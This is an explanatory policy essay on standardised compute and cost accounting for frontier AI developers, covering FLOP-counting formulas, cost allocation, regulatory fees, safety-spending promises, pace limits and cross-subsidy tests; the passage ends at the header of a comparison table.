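# Standardised cost and compute accounting for overseeing AI developers

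## What are cost and compute accounts, and why would a regulator want them?

Standardised cost and compute accounting is a proposed duty on companies that train the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each company would record its computing work, training data and development spending under one set of rules and report the results to a regulator. No known law requires all of this. Some laws require part of it, usually one figure for the computing work that went into a model, and publicly traded companies file accounts of their spending for investors. Electricity and telephone companies, by contrast, have for decades kept regulatory accounts, which follow the regulator's rules and are separate from the accounts that shareholders see.

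The companies in question are frontier developers, meaning those that train models at or near the highest current capability, though laws define the group in different ways. BlueDot Impact's AI policy explainer, *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?*, names three inputs to their models: data, algorithms and compute. "Compute" means both the processing that chips do and their capacity to do it. Algorithms are ideas and data costs almost nothing to copy, but compute comes from chips that somebody has to buy, house and power. This leaves invoices and logs, which is much of compute's appeal to regulators.

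### How a developer makes a frontier model

Development starts with experiments. Researchers train many small models to compare designs, data mixtures and settings, and discard most of them. This work uses chip time and the hours of highly paid staff.

The next stage is pre-training, one long run in which software feeds the model a vast amount of text, code and images. The software adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next piece of the material well. The run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, along with the developer's largest stock of data.

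Post-training, the later stage of training, turns the predictor into a usable product. Developers train it on worked examples and on people's ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. Some of the training material may be synthetic data, which an AI model has generated. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The distinction between training a model and running it matters to an accountant, but these methods blur it because a model has to run to produce the material that it, or another model, then trains on.

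Staff and outside evaluators test the trained model by setting it examinations, trying to provoke dangerous behaviour and recording its errors. The developer then deploys the model to customers and uses it within the company. Testing and deployment both use inference compute, the operations that run a trained model, and deployment keeps using it as long as the model stays in service.

Real projects are less orderly than this sequence. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (2026), a technical specification from the two main international standards organisations, warns that poor data can force a developer to retrain a model, and it devotes several clauses to detecting and recovering from failed runs. A counting rule has to specify whether to include failed runs in a model's total.

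### FLOP, accelerators and clusters

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Readers easily confuse the two because writers use "FLOPs" for both.

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines these chips as specialised integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations, including graphics processing units (GPUs) and tensor processing units (TPUs). It uses a broader term, "AI hardware", for the chips together with their networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. A cluster is a large group of accelerators connected by a fast network so that they can share one job. The distinction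 between the chips and the other hardware matters much more when counting money than when counting operations, because the other hardware adds to the cost but does little of the computation.

Chips rarely reach their peak speed because they have to wait for data, for one another and for repairs. Utilisation is the share of the peak that they achieve in practice. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, includes the calculation for one very small job, in which 8 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ran for 900 seconds at 30% utilisation. Multiplying the four numbers gives 4.86 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about two million times as much.

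### Four kinds of figure that look alike

Figures such as "10²⁵ FLOP" can come from very different sources, but in public discussion people tend to treat them all as the same kind of fact.

A figure for training compute may be an outside estimate. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe making one by either counting the operations that the model's design implies or working from the chip time that training took. Researchers outside the company seldom have the logs, so they fill the gaps with assumptions, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues were themselves unsure of the right utilisation rate. Such estimates are useful for following an industry, but they are a weak basis for a legal duty because the developer can always say the assumptions are wrong, and nobody else has the information to show whether they are.

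*Thomson* is an unusually full voluntary disclosure by a developer, listing the chips, seconds, peak speed and utilisation for each stage of training. It puts the training compute for the larger model of the family at about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, based on some 88,000 hours of chip time. That total depends on utilisation rates that the developer measured while training the smaller model. If the developer had assumed a flat 30% instead, the total for the same chip hours would have been less than half as large. Nothing requires other companies to estimate utilisation the same way, or to publish at all.

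A legal requirement to report figures does not necessarily mean that anyone checks them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews compute rules in three jurisdictions, including the EU's AI Act and the United States' Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked. All the rules relied on self-reported figures, and none had an independent technical way to verify that the figures were accurate or that a developer had declared every relevant run.

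Under uniform accounting rules, every regulated firm keeps a running record using the same categories, definitions and rules for dividing shared costs. A developer can produce a required figure from a spreadsheet just before the deadline, without keeping such a record. With the record, an official could draw many figures, including some that nobody thought to request when the activity took place.

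### The five steps of an accounting system

Any such ledger depends on five operations: measuring, classifying, allocating, reporting and auditing.

Measuring means recording the raw quantities as they arise. Compute records are mostly logs from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips; cost records are invoices, payroll and electricity bills. Much of this record-keeping already happens. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observes that many large companies have built internal systems to log and annotate compute by project, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft give their cloud customers tools to do the same. It also notes that many programming tools for tracking compute estimate it rather than measure it, while others work with only one vendor's equipment.

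Classifying assigns each logged job to a category, so the totals depend on how the categories are defined. The Sustainable AI Coalition, which works on the environmental footprint of AI, defines "AI compute" as the hardware and software resources that a model requires in training, validation, inference or deployment. The EU threshold concerns training alone. Two developers could therefore report their "AI compute" in good faith even though only one of them included a year of customer traffic.

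Allocation means dividing a shared cost or resource among the activities that use it. Cloud companies already face this problem with carbon emissions, since many customers use one data centre. *Carbon accounting in the Cloud* (2024) divides energy and emissions by a physical measure that tracks consumption where one exists, and by an economic measure otherwise. This is in line with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the common rulebook for corporate emissions. An AI developer faces the same problem when one cluster trains models at night and serves customers by day.

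The following example uses invented figures to show how much the allocation rule can matter. Suppose a developer runs a cluster of 10,000 accelerators for 30 days, at an all-in cost of $3 per chip-hour.

| Use of the cluster (invented figures) | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run of model A | 4.50 million | $13.50 million |
| Experiments for model A | 0.90 million | $2.70 million |
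| Serving customers | 1.44 million | $4.32 million |
| Idle | 0.36 million | $1.08 million |
| Total | 7.20 million | $21.60 million |

If the developer counts only the final run, model A cost $13.5 million in chip time. If it adds the experiments, and charges all the idle time to model A because it built the cluster for training, the cost is $17.28 million, or 28% more. Both figures come from the same logs, and neither is false. If two companies spent the same amount but used these different methods, a regulator comparing their accounts would wrongly conclude that one had spent more.

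Reporting determines what the company discloses, to whom, how often, and whether for the whole firm, each model or each run. In an audit, an independent person checks the reported figure against the logs and invoices. Auditing comes last because the auditor needs a rule to check against. In the invented example, an auditor without an allocation rule could confirm the chip-hours but could not determine whether $13.5 million or $17.28 million was correct.

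### The Georgetown proposal

CSET has made the most direct case for a common standard. It notes that companies track money, energy and carbon emissions by shared accounting standards but have no generally accepted standard for compute. A firm that rents chips from several cloud providers has no equivalent of Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the American rules for company accounts, which let a firm with accounts at several banks consolidate them into one set of books. In some large companies, even the divisions measure compute differently. Without consistent records, CSET argues, neither audit nor due diligence is really possible.

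The institute names four uses. Companies, especially small ones, could adopt ready-made tools instead of inventing their own, and could compare performance across cloud providers. Organisations could trace the environmental effects of their computing more precisely. The institute points out that developers who publish figures for a final training run usually leave out earlier runs. Researchers and policymakers could see how compute is distributed and whether access to it is fair. The fourth use is closest to safety regulation. Larger models sometimes show capabilities that smaller ones lacked, and a consistent count of training compute would let organisations apply extra safeguards and tests to models trained with more compute.

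The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a compute threshold as a way to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny through reporting and evaluation. A 2024 essay on the legal site Lawfare gives compute policy three broader goals: making AI development more visible, steering resources towards desirable purposes, and enforcing rules. Uniform accounts would serve visibility most directly, because steering and enforcement also need legal powers that accounts don't provide.

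CSET's proposal is also narrower than the duty that opened this discussion. It asks standards bodies and industry to agree on a method of accounting for compute, but does not ask for a law that compels developers to use the method and file the results. It leaves development spending to existing accounting rules, which are themselves untidy. The accounting firm Crowe lists three parts of the American accounting code that are relevant to AI built into products for sale, covering software, research and development, and revenue. In September 2025 the body that writes the code replaced its staged test for software that companies develop for their own use with a looser one, which depends on whether a project will probably be completed. Common rules for compute would leave plenty of room for judgement, as the rules for money do, but compute has no body that writes the rules and keeps revising them.

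### Has anyone begun to write the standard?

CSET called on three bodies by name: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE. Public records to November 2026 show no sign that any of them, or the European standards bodies, has begun a standard for compute accounting. Some of the lists are incomplete, so they could omit an early-stage project.

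In its "Zero Drafts" pilot, NIST writes a preliminary text and hands it to a standards organisation. NIST offered four topics (documentation of datasets and models, testing and evaluation, the risks of synthetic content, and basic concepts and terms) and took up the first two. The documentation draft came out in July 2026 as a set of guidance and templates, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Such a template could include a field for training compute, but the field alone would not standardise how developers calculate the figure. NIST's most recent draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns how much an AI system helps people to perform a task ("SI", for super intelligence, is the current administration's term for AI).

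The American government also has little spare capacity for the work. The NIST centre behind the November draft receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

ISO works on AI through a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, counts 44 standards published by the committee by July 2026 and 48 more in preparation. The sheet names only the major ones, and compute accounting is not among them. The specification on training efficiency covers a related subject, how to shorten training and use less hardware, but it advises engineers and gives no method for two firms to produce comparable totals. One of the committee's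 working groups has "computational characteristics" in its title, but the documents in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 5* catalogue are about computing approaches and measuring how well models classify things.

A standard could carry more weight in Europe. Once the European Commission has accepted a harmonised standard and cited it in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested such standards, from risk management to cybersecurity. One of these is record-keeping, which here means the logs that an AI system generates, not the developer's accounts. The requested standards support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. For general-purpose models, which include frontier models, the Commission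 has endorsed a voluntary code of practice.

The closest existing standards work all concerns environmental impact. ISO/IEC's *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025) surveys possible metrics, including workload and resource use, and the European committee is preparing a standard on evaluating environmental impact. IEEE has gone furthest towards measurement. Since June 2024 a working group has been drafting its *Standard for Measurement of Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which is meant to harmonise measurements of "compute intensity" and to separate AI computing from general-purpose computing in data centres. In September 2025 IEEE began a second project, the *Standard for Assessment Method for Carbon Emission Measurement*, which is meant to define which activities count as part of training a model in an emissions assessment.

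Someone drawing up compute accounts could borrow a good deal from these drafts, especially their boundaries around training and their methods for dividing a shared data centre. The accounts would still need a different output, because none of the environmental projects is designed to produce a total of FLOP or dollars for each model. IEEE gives energy use as its example of compute intensity, but energy is a poor proxy for operations because a newer chip performs more of them with the same electricity.

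A regulator that wanted uniform accounts would have to write most of the rules itself or commission them. Whether it should do so depends on whether the accounts would improve any decision about a developer, what they would cost the companies and the regulator to build and maintain, and how old the figures would be by the time an official could act on them.

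## Which oversight decisions would need cost figures?

Cost-based oversight is regulation in which a legal duty, limit, fee or price depends on how much a firm spends or how much compute it uses. Five decisions would use these figures directly: choosing which developers to regulate, charging them to fund the regulator, checking promises about safety spending, enforcing a limit on the pace of development, and controlling prices. Price control includes policing cross-subsidy, where a company covers its losses on one service with its profits on another. Most proposed AI safety rules don't depend on spending or compute. For example, a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities works the same way whether the model cost $10 million or $1 billion.

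No law sets the requirements in the table below. They are judgements about how much error each decision could tolerate.

| Decision | Figure needed | Precision | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers to regulate | Planned and actual training compute for each model; sometimes company revenue | A factor of two is enough far from the threshold; a few per cent close to it | Before and after each large run; revenue yearly |
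| Fees | Each developer's share of the industry total | A few per cent, with one method for all | Yearly |
| Safety spending | Money or compute spent on safety, and the total | A few percentage points | Yearly or quarterly |
| Pace limits | Compute by purpose; start and end dates of runs | About 1% of total compute, if the allowance is small | Monthly or continuously |
| Prices and cross-subsidy | Cost of each service, including shared costs | A few per cent, because errors pass into prices | Yearly, and at each price review |

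### Choosing which developers to regulate

A regulator with limited staff has to decide which developers to watch. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds often imperfect but necessary for this, and give compute in FLOP and the number of users as examples. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explains why governments settled on compute. Governments would rather tie scrutiny to a model's capabilities, but these are often discovered only after training, or even after release, whereas a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. That doesn't establish how well compute identifies risky models.

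Belfield would require developers to notify the government of each planned frontier run, a duty that might expand to include risk assessment or approval in advance. Accounts cover only past runs, so the regulator would also need a forecast of the FLOP each planned run will use, and later the actual figure. Comparing the two would also help the regulator judge how far to trust the company's next forecast.

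For most models, a rough compute estimate is enough. If a developer estimates 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of two, the model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ either way. At 1.1 × 10²⁵, the model's status may depend on whether the rules count failed runs. Companies near the threshold have an incentive to argue about such details, so a common rule is most useful for their models.

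Some laws add a test of company size. California's SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a figure that ordinary financial accounts already supply. A regulator could make this decision alone with one compute figure per model and one revenue figure per company. Bommasani and colleagues advise that policymakers should be able to replace the metric itself as technology changes, which is a stronger reason for fuller accounts. A regulator with several years of consistent records could test a new threshold against them before adopting it.

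### Paying for the regulator

Governments often recover the cost of supervision from the companies they supervise. An AI regulator could charge each developer a share of its budget in proportion to the developer's compute or development spending.

For a fee of this kind, it matters more that developers count compute the same way than that their totals are accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator has a budget of $60 million and three developers report 50, 30 and 20 units of compute. They pay $30 million, $18 million and $12 million. If all three leave out a fifth of their compute, the fees stay the same. If only the largest does so, its count falls to 40 and its fee to $26.7 million, and the other two together pay $3.3 million more. With a threshold, even an undercount shared by every company matters, because it could take them all below the line.

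The European Union has already had a dispute over such a method. Under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, the European Commission charges the largest platforms a supervisory fee based on their average monthly users, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong type of legal act. An AI fee would also need its counting rule set out in the right type of legal act. It would not need a detailed ledger, and a fee based on revenue would not require compute figures.

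### Checking promises to spend on safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. To check whether a company does this, a regulator needs its safety budget and its total AI research and development budget, and both depend on definitions. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its commercial value, so it is unclear how much of that work belongs in the safety budget.

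In July 2023 OpenAI made a narrower promise, to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a "Superalignment" team for the work. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. OpenAI appears never to have published a figure for what the team received, so the evidence that it broke the promise consists of testimony, which no published accounts confirm or refute.

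Accounts would have helped only if OpenAI had also defined its promise more precisely. The phrase "secured to date" fixes the total at its level in July 2023. For example, a company that had secured 100 units of compute by then and used 1,000 over the next four years could keep the promise with 20 units, or 2% of what it used. Many readers would have taken the promise to mean a fifth of all the company's computing.

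The choice between money and compute matters too. In November 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). This change would show up immediately in a payroll account but might barely show in a compute account.

The most developed proposal for a compulsory share is in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It suggests that developers should eventually have to spend at least 25% of their compute on safety research, or donate that compute to outside safety organisations. The group doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, since most projects mix the two and the company knows far more about them than the regulator does. It therefore proposes to test instead whether the company publishes the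 results and, with limited exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors.

It is easier to check whether research was published than what it was for, but AI Futures Project acknowledges that developers might keep their best production code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to the models they sell. The group suggests starting with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it if the arrangement works.

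### Enforcing a limit on pace

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means of deliberately slowing AI development across the whole industry (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Their reason was that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

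*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed in September with a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei sees the evaluators as the way to verify any commitment about pace.

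In his second essay, in November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Anthropic had also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Parekh's summary, Amodei proposes legislation with a wait of 60 to 90 days and capability thresholds that would stop a developer from training or deploying a model without matching gains in safety. None of these limits requires a cost figure, because they are based on days or capabilities.

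Compute records could still help to verify them. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the delayed run's original start date or will see the real one. An auditor with dated cluster logs could establish when the run began, but the original date would be on record only if the company had filed a forecast. The 14-day wait is harder to check because it exempts safety work. The logs would show that staff had run the new model, but the auditor would still have to find out whether they ran it for safety work.

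AI Futures Project proposes a limit on how developers divide their compute, which could not work without compute accounts. A developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check how it divided its compute. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a pause.

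Small recording errors can hide large breaches of this rule. If a developer records 3% of its total compute as customer service when it was capability research, the research takes 8% of the total instead of the permitted 5%, an excess of 60%. A developer could also pass research through its customers, for instance by having an outside firm generate training data with its model and send the data back. AI Futures Project would prevent this by forbidding developers to buy AI-generated data or to train on customer data, so the auditor would have to track data as well as compute.

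A limit on compute also weakens as methods improve, because developers learn to get more from each operation. Pachocki has proposed using log-perplexity, which would reflect such gains. It scores how badly a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, in material it has not seen, so lower is better. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in their ability to monitor AI systems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator at the evaluation organisation METR who thinks this is much better than using compute alone, because efficiency gains account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

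Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per token, so these models would look closer to a fixed limit than they are. Scoring per character would remove that distortion, but the companies would still need a common test text, and OpenAI measured its models on its own private code.

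Any pace limit would need frequent figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits trend lines in which OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* puts a recent OpenAI milestone at about 0.76. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the recent one, so a regulator that received accounts once a year might learn of it only afterwards.

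### Controlling prices and cross-subsidy

Of the five uses, price control would demand the most from the accounts and is also the most remote. The case for it rests on the idea of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argues that some AI applications may fit this description, because they are expensive to develop and get better as more people use them. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he and Ganesh Sitaraman propose applying the tools of utility law, such as separating lines of business and requiring equal treatment of customers, to the concentrated parts of the AI industry.

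Critics of such proposals doubt that utility rules suit a fast-changing market. In *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities* (2013), Adam Thierer argued that such rules would discourage innovation and protect established firms from newcomers. The objection has some force for AI models. Amodei himself says that the leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", which doesn't sound like a natural monopoly. The objection has less force for hardware. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, so a regulator looking for utility-like market power might do better to start with chips than with AI models.

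To set a price, a regulator would need to know what each service costs, including its share of the training bill. A regulator checking for cross-subsidy would also face the difficulty of dividing up that bill. Gerald Faulhaber's test in *Cross-Subsidization: Pricing in Public Enterprises* (1975) partly avoids this by checking whether a service's revenue covers its incremental cost, which is the cost the firm would save by dropping the service.

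Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and supports two services (all figures invented). The chatbot costs $100 million to run and earns $150 million. The business service costs $80 million to run and earns $330 million. The company exactly breaks even. Dropping the chatbot would save $100 million but lose $150 million in revenue, so business customers would have to pay more for the company to break even. By Faulhaber's test, they are therefore not subsidising the chatbot. But if the accounts charge half the training cost to each service, the chatbot shows a $100 million loss, which could make it look subsidised. A regulator therefore needs to see each service's running cost separately from the shared cost.

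### What a regulator gains from seeing costs

Economists have studied this question most closely for regulated monopolies. David Baron and Roger Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, consider a regulator that knows the range of a firm's possible costs but not the actual figure. If the regulator asks, a low-cost firm gains by claiming high costs. The regulator can design a schedule of prices and payments that makes honesty the most profitable choice, but the low-cost firm then keeps some extra profit in return for revealing its costs. To limit that profit, the regulator sets higher-cost firms' prices above their marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), so customers buy less than they otherwise would.

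Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, give the regulator a set of accounts. It can now see the total cost, although it cannot tell how much of it is unavoidable and how much is waste. This lets it make the payment depend on the cost:

payment = F + s × C

Here C is the cost in the accounts, F is a fixed sum, and s is the share of the cost that the regulator reimburses, from 0 to 1. When the firm saves a dollar, the payment it receives falls by s dollars and it keeps the remaining 1 − s. With full reimbursement, s is 1 and the firm keeps none of the saving.

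Suppose a company's AI service costs $100 million a year to run, and its engineers could cut this to $90 million. The work would cost the company $4 million in effort and disruption that do not appear in the accounts. In each row of the table, F gives the company a profit of $5 million if it does not make the cut.

| Payment rule (invented figures, $ million) | Payment if costs stay at 100 | Payment if costs fall to 90 | Profit if costs stay at 100 | Profit if costs fall to 90, after effort |
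|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reimbursement (F = 5, s = 1) | 105 | 95 | 5 | 1 |
| Half reimbursement (F = 55, s = 0.5) | 105 | 100 | 5 | 6 |
| Fixed payment (F = 105, s = 0) | 105 | 105 | 5 | 11 |

Under full reimbursement, the company would lose $4 million by cutting costs, so it doesn't, and the payment stays at $105 million. Under a fixed payment, it cuts costs and keeps the whole saving. Under half reimbursement, it still has a reason to cut them, and customers or taxpayers pay $5 million less. The regulator could not offer this middle arrangement without accounts, because it has to know the cost to reimburse half of it. Laffont and Tirole conclude that the regulator should offer a menu of contracts, from which the most efficient firms choose a fixed payment and the others choose some reimbursement.

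The theory supports cost accounts most directly where a regulator sets a price or a government buys a service at cost. It also points to a weakness in safety-spending rules. If a developer must use a quarter of its compute for safety and finds a way to run the same tests with half the chips, it cannot keep the saving. It has to find more safety work or relabel other work as safety. The public benefits if the extra work is useful, but the accounts show only that the developer used the compute.

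## How is training compute counted?

A limit or safety quota stated in compute needs a rule for counting compute. Compute can be estimated from chip time or from the model's design, and the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. Disagreement over which work to count makes a larger difference. For the hypothetical project at the end of this section, the total varies by a factor of three depending on whose rules the developer follows.

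### Counting from the hardware

The hardware-based method is the multiplication that the *Thomson* report used for its small job:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to two real models without naming them. Model B generates images, and its documentation records 200,000 hours of chip time on A100 accelerators. That is 7.2 × 10⁸ chip-seconds, which takes the place of N × L. The Commission assumes a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%:

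7.2 × 10⁸ × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

Model H is a language model whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which are about three times as fast. At the same utilisation, the training used about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The 50% utilisation figure is an assumption, and Model B's classification could depend on it. The Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided that the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. At 40% utilisation, Model B's training compute would be 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is below that threshold. Utilisation of 40% would be quite ordinary. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

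A chip's peak speed is higher for less precise numbers, and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles it. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so H has to be the peak speed for the number format used in training. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

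Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals little about the model's design. Its weakness is that a chip's utilisation log records how busy the chip was but not which jobs it was running, so the log can't be used to separate the compute of two jobs that share a chip. If a developer's counting rules exclude some kinds of work, the developer may therefore have to run that work on separate chips or count it another way.

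### Counting from the model's design

The architecture-based method needs only two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. If the model processes the same text twice, those tokens count twice.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Two come from the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. The software multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. The other four come from the backward pass, when the software works out how to reduce the error in the prediction. It does one multiplication and one addition to find how the parameter should change, and another of each to pass the error back to the previous layer.

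The Commission uses this method for most of its examples. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Model C has only 600 million parameters, but it trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. This makes the smaller model the one above the 10²³ line. Model G made 164 passes over a dataset of 61 billion tokens, so its token count D is about 10 trillion. Using the dataset's size as D would make its training compute 164 times too small.

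A developer plans both numbers before training starts, but many companies keep them secret from outsiders.

### When six is the wrong number

The formula leaves out most of the computation in attention, the process by which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. In a standard design, it adds a fraction of roughly T ÷ (12 × W) to the formula's total, where T is the length of the text in tokens and W is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. For a hypothetical model with a width of 4,000, texts of 8,000 tokens add about 17%. Texts of 128,000 tokens add about 270%, so the formula would count little more than a quarter of the computation.

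Long texts have usually made up only a small part of training. Erben and colleagues check the simple formula against Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the detailed calculation.

The Commission's test for when the formula is safe to use appears to contain an error. The test, given in a footnote, is whether the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the text length, but the extra computation from attention depends on the model's width. A model with a billion parameters would pass this test even on texts of 100 million tokens, where attention would account for nearly all the computation.

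Other designs need a different P or a different multiplier:

- A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P should include only those. If an invented model has 600 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time, putting the full number into the formula overstates the compute 15-fold.
- Developers sometimes freeze part of a model while they train the rest. A frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, because the software doesn't work out how to change it.
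- Generating text needs only the forward pass. The cost of making synthetic data is therefore about 2 × P × D, where P belongs to the model that writes the data and D is the number of tokens it processes.

The formula can fail completely for reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. Language models that learn from many attempts at a task raise the same problem, though the proportions vary.

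The study is less convincing on models with one-bit parameters. It suggests cutting the multiplier from 6 to as little as 0.16 because their operations use about 38 times less energy. But using less energy doesn't reduce the number of operations, and the study elsewhere advises counting all operations equally, whatever their precision.

### Two meanings of utilisation

During the forward pass, the software produces intermediate results that it needs again for the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again later, which is called recomputation. If the software recomputes everything, it does a second forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight.

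Erben and colleagues define model FLOP utilisation as the number of tokens the system processes per second, divided by the most it could process at the chips' peak speed. This measure excludes recomputed operations. Hardware FLOP utilisation includes every operation the chips perform, so with full recomputation, a run with a model utilisation of 30% has a hardware utilisation of 40%.

The Commission excludes recomputation, so its formula, C = N × L × H × U, needs model utilisation for U. However, its instructions specify only "GPU utilisation", so a developer could reasonably enter either model or hardware utilisation. Using hardware utilisation makes the total a third higher.

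### Four sets of counting rules

*Measuring Training Compute*, a short brief from the Frontier Model Forum, recommends how developers should count compute. The Forum is an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They define training compute in two ways. For the 10²³ threshold, a developer counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table below uses the broader definition.

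Erben and colleagues offer model guidance, which the Commission has not adopted as its own position. They would count a computation as training compute if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for standards that cover development cost as well as compute. The principles are meant to produce standards that leave little room for gaming, don't discourage developers from reducing risks, and work consistently across companies and jurisdictions. The first principle covers compute used for work that feeds into the final AI system. The entries for synthetic data and rejected samples in the last column apply that principle.

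| Type of compute | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
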